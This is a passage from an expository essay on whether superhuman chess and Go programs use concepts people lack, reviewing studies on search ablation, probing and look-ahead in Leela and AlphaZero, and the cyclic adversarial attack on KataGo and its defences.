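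AlphaGo's corner invasion looks like a recombined concept by this standard. A professional can describe it in a sentence, and at least one had already used it in an official game when Baker and Fan wrote. Move 37 is harder to classify, because one move in one position cannot show that an idea transfers to other positions. KataGo's developer suggests that today's professionals may have acquired some of the intuition behind such moves by practising with programs, mostly without being able to put it into words. If an experiment confirmed this, the intuition could reasonably be called a new concept. But strong players have always had intuitions that they could not explain to weaker ones, and the developer places move 37 on a continuum with the moves by top professionals that surprise amateurs.

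### Where the views disagree about facts

Much of the dispute comes down to four questions that evidence can help to answer.

1. How much of a system's strength survives without search? If speed explains nearly everything, a game-playing network that has to move on its first impression should drop to the level of good human players or below. If it stays well above them, its judgement must be better than theirs, although that judgement could still consist of familiar concepts in better proportions.
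2. Which concepts do the networks hold? On the intermediate view, familiar concepts should account for almost everything that a network uses to evaluate a position. Those who believe in new concepts expect a remainder that helps the system win and that no existing term describes.
3. Can people learn what the systems have and they lack? Universalists expect that they can, given time and good teaching. If the gap is like the one between dogs and people, even the best experts should gain nothing from any number of examples.
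4. Do some truths have no short explanation? The first three questions assume that there is an idea behind a correct answer. A chess move might instead win only because thousands of separate variations all happen to work out, with no pattern that connects them. There would then be no concept for the machine to have or for people to learn, and anyone who wanted to check the move would have to go through the variations or trust a program that had done so.

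## How much strength remains when search is removed

Speed is the easiest source of strength to remove from a machine. An experimenter can slow a chess engine down, or make it play the move its network rates highest without searching, and measure how many rating points it loses.

### Slowing an engine down

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) slowed down Stockfish 8, a version from 2016 that scored positions with handwritten features. At full speed it was rated about 3,400. Hippke ran 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, slower copies of it and several older engines, then converted the results into computer speeds in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Stockfish 8 fell to Kasparov's level, about 2,850, at 68 MIPS, roughly 1,500 times slower than full speed. A desktop computer with a 486 processor ran at about that speed in 1994, three years before IBM used 480 special-purpose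 chips to beat Kasparov.

Hippke's rerun a year later, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, counted positions directly. Stockfish 8 had a rating of 3,302 when it examined 17.5 million positions per move. Halving that number lowered the rating by only 14 points, but halvings at low counts lowered it far more, by 335 points between 8,500 positions and 4,300. Stockfish reached Kasparov's level at roughly 90,000 positions per move. Deep Blue, at 200 million a second, could examine 36 billion in three minutes, about 400,000 times as many. The rerun also moved the date when a desktop computer could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997, still about ten years before the PC programs of the time reached his level.

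Speed alone can't explain how Stockfish 8 matches Deep Blue while searching so few positions. Stockfish's programmers had better methods for choosing which lines to follow and for scoring the positions at the end of them. Engine and human ratings are not directly comparable, but an error of 100 points would shift the point where they cross by only about one halving of the search.

Better methods are not necessarily new concepts, though, and people designed Stockfish 8's features. Speed still mattered a great deal, because the program lost 1,400 points when it examined about 1/4,000 as many positions. Even at Kasparov's level, it examined about 250 times as many positions as he could in three minutes.

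### Playing on the first impression

AlphaZero beat Stockfish while searching about one position for every 900 that Stockfish searched, based on the rates that Silver and colleagues give. It still searched a lot, so a cleaner test removes search entirely.

DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero, a Go program trained without human games, with and without search. With search, its rating was 5,185. When it played its network's preferred move without searching, its rating was 3,055. The rating formula implies that the version without search would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. That exact figure is unreliable because a gap this large is estimated through chains of intermediate opponents, but the loss of strength is very large. The network alone was still a strong player, rated slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in 2015 (3,144). The version that beat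 Lee Sedol was rated 3,739.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They tested three versions of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design. One version played the move the policy network rated highest. Another used the value network to evaluate the position after each legal move and played the move with the best result. The full version ran 400 simulations of tree search per move.

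| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

In this tournament between programs, search added between 440 and 693 Elo points. With a 440-point gap, Leela's value network would score about 7 per cent against the full engine.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own network, which never searched. They took 10 million human games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one computer about 24 years. The network learned to predict these estimates and played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It solved about 95 per cent of the test puzzles. Fewer than 2 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data,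 so memory can't account for the results.

This network reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast games on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues called grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. They suggest that ratings from the two groups of players may not be comparable, that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network also had some help from Stockfish, which chose among its top five moves when all of them seemed certain to win. Otherwise, the network could keep switching between winning plans without finishing the game.

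Leela's networks are now stronger than the one built by Ruoss and colleagues. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and adapts to the ways pieces move. Its policy alone has a rating of 2,374, which is 75 points above the network of Ruoss and colleagues, and it uses about a fiftieth of the computation per move. Picking moves by its value estimates raises the rating to 2,466. The network's better judgement also improves play with search. It added more than 100 points to the full Leela engine, which went on to win several computer tournaments ahead of Stockfish.

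In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained this network further by having it play itself without search. The best version gained about 17 points, with an uncertainty of 8. They avoid calling such networks "grandmaster" because the evidence from games against people consists of fast online games and a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2,100. Nobody has tested the networks in games where players have hours to think.

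On this evidence, chess networks without search play at about the level of human masters, and their superhuman strength depends on search. That favors speed as the explanation, but the comparison puts the network at a disadvantage. Its human opponents on Lichess had a few minutes for each game and could calculate variations, while the network had to choose each move without looking ahead. A fairer test of judgement would make both sides move immediately. The network might well win that test against players who beat it in slow games.

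### Looking ahead inside the network

A network without search may still look ahead. It processes a position in a fixed sequence of layers, and each layer builds on the ones before it. One layer could represent a knight on a square it might move to, and a later layer could represent what the knight would attack from there. A layer after that could represent whether the move is good. The network would produce no list of future positions to inspect, but its calculation would follow the same order as a short search.

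In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested for look-ahead in a 15-layer Leela network. The network is a transformer, which uses components called attention heads to move information between parts of its input, here the 64 squares. They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because a player can find easy moves by habit. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The paper counts each side's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

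Their first experiment used activation patching. They made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weaker one's. They then patched activity from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how much this lowered the log odds of the correct move, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of all other moves combined. Patching the square where the third move lands, h4 in the example, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average at layer 10, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most damaging of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle lowered them by only 0.55.

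The important square also changed from layer to layer. In the early layers it was the square the researchers had altered, then the destination of the third move, and finally the destination of the first. One would expect this if the network works out a future move and then uses it to choose the current one.

The next step was to find the part of the network that carries the information back. Each attention head has a table of 4,096 numbers that sets how much information each square takes from every other. In one head in layer 12, the number linking the third move's destination to the first move's was often the largest. Setting that number to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect. The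 whole network has about 1.5 million such numbers, so the large effect of removing one is strong evidence that the information takes a specific route.

Other heads seem to compute what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads that each link squares a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. When they blocked the relevant piece's heads from passing on information from the third move's destination, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the longer puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

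Finally, they trained a probe to predict the destination of the third move from the network's activity, given the destination of the first. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

These results concern difficult tactical puzzles and a single line of play, so they don't show that the network looks ahead in every position or compares alternatives. The effects were also weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer lines and found weaker traces of the fifth and seventh moves. In puzzles with two good first moves, disturbing the later part of one line often made the network favor the other, which suggests that it compares them. Cruz could not determine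 whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The same head carried information back from the third, fifth and seventh moves when the landing squares formed similar patterns, so the network may have learned a general procedure that works by recognizing patterns.

### Solutions that the network loses

Looking ahead does not guarantee a good move. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to trace how a newer Leela network chose among candidate moves, and found that it processed them along largely separate paths. In one position, White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. Lin and colleagues traced the checkmate's lower probability to defence-related features that had too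 much influence on the choice.

Such a failure is rare for a mate in one, but *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports thousands of related cases in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. The researchers read off a move after each layer by skipping the remaining layers and sending the activity straight to the part of the network that chooses moves. In a tournament among the resulting players, the one that used only the input, before any layer, had a rating of 351. The rating was 993 after six layers and 1,117 after twelve, and the last three layers raised it to 2,268. These ratings may understate what the early layers contain, because training never required their activity to be readable in this way.

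The correct solution to a puzzle sometimes appeared in a middle layer of the network but was gone by the final layer. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles"; the same criteria gave 23,601 solved puzzles. About 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. In 97 per cent of cases, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move.

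One explanation is luck, since a network whose preferred move changes across 15 layers will sometimes favour the right one by accident. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's destination was again unusually important, the same attention head carried the information back, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. So the network was still looking ahead along the winning line even though it ultimately chose another move.

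They suspected that a bias towards safe play was overriding the solution. Using Stockfish 8's handwritten features, they measured how each layer's preferred moves affected threats and king safety, and found that late layers shifted from attack towards protection. They then used ordinary positions to calculate which change in a layer's activity would reduce the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. Applying this change near the end of the network recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

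This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but it doesn't show that every recovered answer came from look-ahead. In a separate test set, the same change also let the network solve about a third of the puzzles it had not solved at any layer. Across that set, it solved 519 more puzzles but lost 129 that it had previously solved. A generally more aggressive player would do better on puzzles, because the solutions are so often sacrifices. Solving more puzzles also need not mean stronger play. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network on puzzles alone, it solved 96.8 per cent of them, up from 93.9, but lost about 260 rating points in games.

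Search usually corrects the mistake. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 per cent of the search's visits went to the correct move. The safe habit presumably helps in most games, and search finds the correct move when it doesn't.

### Skill without extra time

If a network can look ahead in its layers, a better player might make more use of the later ones. Litman (September 2026) tested this in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, using Maia-3, a network that imitates human players at a rating the user sets. Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2,500 without changing the network's weights, so Maia-3 ran the same eight layers at every setting and had no extra time.

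For each setting, Litman removed one attention head at a time and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. The average depth of the computation is then

depth = Σ(layer number × effect of that layer's heads) / Σ(effect of that layer's heads)

The average depth weights each layer by the total effect of removing its heads. If that effect were 3 in layer 2 and 1 in layer 6, the average depth would be (2 × 3 + 6 × 1)/4, or 3. For forks that attack the king and queen together, the average moved 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper as the setting rose from 700 to 2,500, with the largest shift for knight forks. The average increased at each of the 18 steps. One early head kept roughly the same effect throughout, while two later ones became four to eight times as important for knight forks.

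Greater confidence in good moves doesn't fully explain why computation moves deeper at higher settings. Litman also examined blunders and found that their computation moved deeper too, even though their probability fell as the setting rose.

The shift to deeper layers was not larger for longer checkmates, as it should be if using deeper layers meant looking further ahead. After subtracting the shift for the best alternative move, it was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three. The later heads may instead make more precise judgements about the present position. Maia-3 also imitates people, so the experiment shows how one network can produce different levels of human play with the same amount of computation, but it is not direct evidence about superhuman play.

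The number of layers seems to limit how far a network can calculate, because the network has to stop after its last layer, while a tree search can continue for as long as it has time. The Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues started from solved 99.9 per cent of mates in one, 92.6 per cent of mates in three and 58.0 per cent of mates in five. Part of this fall occurs because longer mates require the network to find more correct moves. If the position after the first move of a mate in five is about as hard as an ordinary mate in four, which the network solved 77.2 per cent of the time, then it found the first move in about 75 per cent of the mates in five.

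### The search that remains

Turning off tree search leaves other kinds of search in place. A program that tries every legal move and compares the value estimates of the resulting positions is still searching one move ahead. A program that plays its policy network's first choice does not do this, but the network's layers may still compute a line of play several moves ahead.

Like AlphaZero's network, the Leela network that Monroe and colleagues describe learned to propose immediately the moves that a search had found. It trained on games in which an earlier version examined 600 positions before each move. Its rating without search therefore reflects both the calculation it can do in one pass and the results of past searches stored in it during training.

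The network's judgement is only partly stored calculation. The searches it learned from stopped at positions that an earlier network had to evaluate, and that network had learned from the results of still earlier games. By the end of training, the network's strength can't be cleanly divided into a part that came from speed and a part that came from better ideas about chess.

The two strongest kinds of searchless network also learned from different sources. The network of Ruoss and colleagues learned from Stockfish 16, whose evaluation had learned from an earlier Stockfish that used human rules of thumb. Human concepts and a great deal of calculation were therefore enough to produce master-level play without search. Leela learned from self-play, as AlphaZero did, and its best network is only 75 points stronger when it plays its first choice. A difference that small isn't evidence that either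 network has a concept people lack, but it doesn't rule one out.

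## Which human concepts the game networks have and lack

A strong network may judge positions using ideas that every chess player knows, and researchers can look for those ideas in its activity. AlphaZero is a good network to examine because it was trained without human games, so any concept from chess books found in it must have come from play.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues borrowed many of their concepts from Stockfish 8's handwritten features, including material, mobility, king safety, threats and space. They wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player has a fork or a pin. They trained linear probes at each layer of AlphaZero's network and at many points in its training, typically on 100,000 positions, and tested them on 30,000 others. For a concept that takes a range of values, the probe's score was

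r² = 1 − Σ(c − p)² / Σ(c − m)²

Here c is the concept's value in a test position, p is the probe's prediction and m is the average of c over all test positions. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0.

During the first 16,000 of a million training steps, probes could recover very little of Stockfish's overall score for a position. From 64,000 steps on, a probe after the tenth of the network's 20 layers scored above 0.75. Many other concepts began to appear at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results. Probes could detect simple threats in the first few layers. Their accuracy at detecting the opponent's checkmate threats kept rising through the whole network, which fits the learned look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues later found in Leela. Litman notes that the bishop pair shows most clearly in the middle to late layers.

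AlphaZero also learned the concepts in roughly the order people do. McGrath and colleagues predicted its value estimates from piece counts alone, and by 128,000 training steps the fitted piece weights had settled close to the values beginners learn. When they used Stockfish's broader concepts instead, material helped predict the estimates from 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before he saw these results. He thought the version at 32,000 steps had a solid grasp of material, the version at 64,000 understood king safety better, and the version at 128,000 could tell which attacks would succeed.

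Some of AlphaZero's preferences varied by chance between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs gave Black's Berlin defence a probability of about 90 per cent, while the other two gave it less than 8 per cent and preferred a more traditional reply. Human experts long considered the Berlin slightly inferior, until Kramnik championed it, and McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the two replies. An engine's preferences can therefore differ from those of human experts without the engine having any concept that people lack.

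An r² of 0.75 means that a probe can recover three quarters of the variation in Stockfish's score from AlphaZero's activity. Probes measure how much of a human concept the network contains. This does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is also in Stockfish, because a network could contain every concept on the list and much else.

The probes also failed on some concepts, many of them about pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's bishop. AlphaZero may not use these concepts, but the probes could also have missed them. McGrath and colleagues allowed each probe to draw on only a small part of a layer's activity, and information about pawns may be spread over many squares.

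### Go terms in two networks

Go players have a rich vocabulary, much of which is hard to define. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used volunteer reviewers' comments on about 9,500 games. They trained probes to predict from a network's activity whether the comment on a position would mention each of 30 common terms. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random position whose comment uses the term above a random position whose comment does not, so guessing gives 0.5.

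The study compared a network that had learned to imitate human games and played at the level of a good amateur with the network from ELF OpenGo, a program that learned from self-play and won all 20 games against top professionals. "Pincer", a way of attacking a stone near a corner, scored 0.91 in both. "Atari", a threat to capture on the next move, scored 0.69 in the imitation network and 0.73 in ELF's. Reviewers often leave obvious things unsaid, so even a perfect network would not score 1.

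The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97 across all the words tested. ELF's scores were usually a little higher, but such a small difference can hardly explain the gap between a good amateur and a program that beats professionals. ELF's additional strength comes either from search and better use of the same concepts, or from something that reviewers' vocabulary does not cover.

### What a low probe score can mean

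Tomlin and colleagues found simple board patterns in the early layers and the reviewers' more abstract terms mostly in the later ones. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in the searchless chess network that Ruoss and colleagues had trained on Stockfish's evaluations. They probed it for six concepts, including control of the centre, open files and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a knight is secure. Their best probes reached about 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent, compared with about 50 for guessing. They conclude that the network's deeper layers drift towards "alien representations".

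They also tested the network on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, which makes memorised openings useless. On 240 Chess960 positions labelled by experts, probes trained on ordinary chess lost between 1 and 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and the type of probe. The network's play got worse by more than that, falling from grandmaster level to something closer to an amateur's. The value of a central pawn does not depend on where the rooks started, and grandmasters who take up Chess960 still play like grandmasters, so the network's weaker play is good evidence that it relies on familiar configurations more than experts do.

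The fall in accuracy across the layers is harder to interpret. The deeper layers might use a concept that groups positions differently from the human one, as Lomasov and colleagues suppose, but they might also encode the human concept in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Suppose two activations, each either 0 or 1, are equal when a knight has an outpost and different when it doesn't. A linear probe multiplies the activations by weights a and b and adds the results, so positions with an outpost score 0 or a + b, and positions without one score a or b. Both pairs of scores have the same total, so no threshold can separate the two kinds of position. The network's next layer isn't limited to weighted sums and could use this code easily.

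The network may also have used the information and then discarded it. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's activity encodes Stockfish's measures of threats and material most clearly in an early layer, and much less clearly later on. They suggest that the network either discards these quantities after using them in further calculations or keeps them in a non-linear form. The network that Lomasov and colleagues studied outputs only a prediction about one move, so its last layers don't need to retain much information about knight outposts.

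A probe's errors can help distinguish these explanations. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe's output differed most from Stockfish's overall score. In all 12 cases where the probe favoured White much more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of a queen exchange. Stockfish's search plays out exchanges before it evaluates a position, so its evaluation can ignore a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. The differences in these cases came from how the two programs search rather than from how they judge chess.

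Lomasov and colleagues give no comparable reason to prefer the alien explanation. Two of their three probes read activity at only one of the 79 places in the network's input, the one that holds the proposed move, so they would miss anything stored elsewhere. The third probe read all 79 and could detect some non-linear codes, but it was the least accurate, perhaps because it had too few examples. Lomasov and colleagues had fewer than two training positions for each activation their probes could use, while McGrath and colleagues had about six.

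High scores also need careful interpretation. Outposts and open files depend largely on where the pawns stand, and the early layers are close to the raw board, so an accuracy of 80 per cent at layer 2 may reflect the position more than anything the network has worked out. As McGrath and colleagues point out, a network can't add information about a position beyond what its input contains. It can only make that information easier to use, as unscrambling a photograph does.

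### Looking for features without human labels

Because probes cannot discover new concepts, McGrath and colleagues also broke AlphaZero's activity down into 36 recurring patterns per layer, 720 in all, without specifying any concepts in advance. Some made sense, such as one that showed how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Another showed diagonal moves, which reached at most three squares in the first layer and grew longer in later ones, because each step of the network's calculation combines information only from neighbouring squares. McGrath and colleagues could not explain most patterns in the later layers.

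In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) tried to isolate the features that matter for planning. The method compares positions from a good line of play with positions from a worse line that starts at the same point. It trains a sparse autoencoder to represent what the two have in common in one set of features and what distinguishes them in another. In a Leela network, Poupart found one feature that seemed to concern the protection of pieces and another that seemed to concern threats by rooks, but chose both examples by hand. When a simple classifier used the second set of features to label a position as coming from a good line, it was right only 58 per cent of the time, which suggests that these features captured little of what makes a line good.

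Two years later, a larger study by Lin and colleagues had clearer results. It tested whether people could make sense of the features the team had used to trace Leela's choices, and compared these features with single neurons. Three chess players, who did not know which were which, rated the consistency of the situations that activated each one on a scale from 1 to 5. One type of learned feature averaged 4.15, and individual neurons averaged 2.05. The researchers also wrote explicit rules for about 20 features and checked each rule against the positions where its feature was active. The rule for a king's possible moves held every time. One tactical feature seemed to detect skewers, attacks that force a king to move and expose a rook or queen behind it. Its rule held in 72 per cent of the cases where the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 12 per cent of the cases that fitted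 the rule. Lin and colleagues think several features may each cover part of the same human concept.

These features are familiar, and the players rated them as fairly simple. This confirms that Leela uses ordinary chess ideas. But the researchers could write rules only for features they had managed to name, and any new concept would be among the unnamed ones.

Krishnan and Martens (2022), in *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, tested how well short, readable rules can play. They wrote tactics as logical rules. The rule for a fork, for example, suggests moving a piece to a square from which it attacks both the king and another piece. They took seven such patterns from a 1992 program that learned rules from examples, and applied them to about 326,000 positions from online games. They then measured how much worse the suggested moves were than an engine's own choices,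 with a score of 0 meaning they were just as good.

All seven tactics did worse than random legal moves by Stockfish 14's evaluations, scoring between 339 and 748 against 328 for the random moves. Part of the reason may be that the tactics were tested only in positions where they applied, while the random moves came from all positions. A wrong move probably does more damage in a position that allows a fork. But the tactics are also crude, because they don't check whether the opponent can capture the forking piece. Five of the seven did better than random moves when evaluated by an engine that imitates beginners, and Krishnan and Martens conclude that their tactics resemble a beginner's play. The tactics are easy to read, but they came from an old program that learned human patterns, so their weakness doesn't show that strong play is hard to describe briefly.

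### The cyclic attack on KataGo

Go programs provide the clearest case of a concept that people have and a superhuman system lacks. Following it requires only the rule for capturing stones. The empty points directly next to a stone are its liberties. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling its last liberty. A group is permanently safe if it surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent would have to fill both to capture it and may not play in either one while the other is open.

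In the cyclic attack, the attacker lures KataGo into building a large closed loop around a smaller group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the loop from the outside and fills its liberties. A human player would notice that the loop was running out of liberties and rescue it in time, but KataGo plays elsewhere. It estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the attacker captures the loop.

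*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. Its strategy came from this training rather than from a Go player. The program played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because it would have learned little from losing every game, it started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

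The first attacker got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then wrote a rule that prevented such passes and trained a new attacker, which found the loop. Training the new attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

The attacker won all 1,048 of its games when the protected KataGo played without search. It won 97 per cent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any person. The attacker still won 41 of 50 games when KataGo examined a million positions per move, and 36 of 50 at ten million. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

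Search is a weak remedy because it relies on the network's evaluations. If the network evaluates the loop as safe in nearly every position along the losing line, averaging more of these evaluations gives the same wrong result. Search reveals the danger only when it reaches positions close to the capture, and little steers it toward them.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

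The attacking program plays Go very badly and loses to amateurs. By the Elo formula, its 97 per cent score against KataGo would make it about 600 points stronger than KataGo, and so the best player in the world. But the formula works only if one number per player can predict every result. KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker, which beats KataGo, so no set of ratings can predict all of these results. KataGo's rating accurately describes its results against opponents who try to play well, but it doesn't reflect KataGo's vulnerability to the loop.

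### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to repair the weakness by starting a small fraction of its training games, 0.08 per cent at first, from positions with such loops. This worked against the original attacker, which lost 94 per cent of its games to a May 2023 KataGo network playing without any search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against that network, it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing a loop.

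Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against newly trained attackers. The first was the retraining by KataGo's own developer, which had continued for another year. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program built around a transformer, to test whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points one step at a time. The table shows how often each program lost to an attacker trained to beat it.

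| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

More search reduced the damage in some cases. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research, reports that the attacker's win rate against the December network fell from 65 per cent to 27 per cent when the network searched 65,536 positions per move. The nine rounds of training also left KataGo largely safe from the attackers it had trained against. The 42 per cent in the table is the win rate of a final attacker, which Tseng and colleagues trained after KataGo's last round. However, a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions beat the final version in 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move,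 though in only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. Training this attacker took less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the defended program.

Nearly all the successful attacks used a loop of some kind. KataGo's developer confirms in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that the attack on the transformer program and the one that survived the nine rounds both did. In the exception, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It must recapture one to limit the damage, but the rules forbid this because the move would repeat an earlier position. KataGo's network receives a marker for every move that this rule forbids, yet KataGo still gives the stones away. This attacker won 91 per cent of games against searches of 512 positions per move but did worse against deeper searches.

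A later test of a mixed design looks more promising. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional layers with transformer layers, which can connect distant parts of the board directly. In 24 games by the original attacker, the estimated probability of a successful attack was 24 per cent against the mixed network, compared with 70 per cent against an ordinary network of similar size. But KataGo's retraining had also worked against the original attacker and then failed against new ones, so the mixed network would need to be tested against an attacker trained to beat it to show whether it resists the cyclic attack in general.

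The same paper measured another gap, the networks' difficulty in recognizing ladders. In a ladder, one player chases a group across the board in a zigzag, and the outcome depends on whether a distant stone lies in the group's path. Beginners learn to check by following the diagonal with their eyes. An ordinary network recognized ladders correctly 59 per cent of the time and the mixed network 80 per cent. KataGo's programmers had supplied the answer as part of the network's input rather than rely on the network to find it.

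### A mistake that an amateur can see

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the best Go programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs easily learn. But KataGo's network is at least somewhat sensitive to loops. Wang and colleagues compared its activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the loop or left it open. A few channels in layer 26 responded very differently. Retraining against the attack changed the same channels and made the network's response to a closed loop more like its earlier response to an open one. So before retraining, the network distinguished the two shapes but used the difference incorrectly.

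KataGo's developer has suggested that the network learned a local method for deciding whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. A method that passes information from stone to stone could, for example, count the same liberties again each time the information travels around a loop. The transformer program also fails, which makes convolution a less likely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the shapes it misjudges.

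KataGo seems to have a substitute for the human concept of a safe group, which matches the concept in almost every ordinary game but fails on loops. Retraining did not replace the substitute with the general concept, since new attackers succeeded by changing the size of the loop or the stones inside it. People find these variations subtle but no harder to defend against. Having the concept means being able to apply it to all of these loops, as a novice can after understanding that a loop needs liberties like any other group.

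This counts against the view that superhuman systems do what experts do, only faster. An expert with KataGo's speed would not lose the loop of stones, but KataGo loses it even with an hour per move. KataGo judges groups by some method that people don't use, but that method works worse than theirs here, so the case doesn't show that superhuman performance comes from new concepts.

The loop is encouraging for someone checking KataGo's play, because an amateur can count the liberties and show that the program's 99 per cent estimate is wrong, but only if they know where to count. KataGo appeared in 2019, and professionals and enthusiasts used it constantly to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness until their team trained a program to look for weaknesses.

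## Whether grandmasters can learn a machine's concepts

The loops that KataGo misjudges involve a concept that people have and the program lacks. Schut and colleagues looked for the reverse, concepts in the machine-only part of Kim's two circles, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the published version of their 2023 preprint, gives the players' exact scores.

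### Finding a concept by comparing lines of play

Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer of AlphaZero's network. As with a linear probe, the weighted sum of the activations gives a score, which should be higher when the concept is present. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own search instead.

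In any position, the search settles on one line of play and leaves others with lower values or fewer visits. If a concept motivates the chosen line, positions along that line should score higher than positions at the same depth in a rejected one. Let v be the weights, z⁺ₜ the activations t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ the activations at the same depth in the rejected line. The method then solves this problem:

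minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

Here T is the length of the line and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Keeping this sum small pushes most weights to zero, which implements the requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the inequality as written, so a working version must also require a minimum gap between the two scores.

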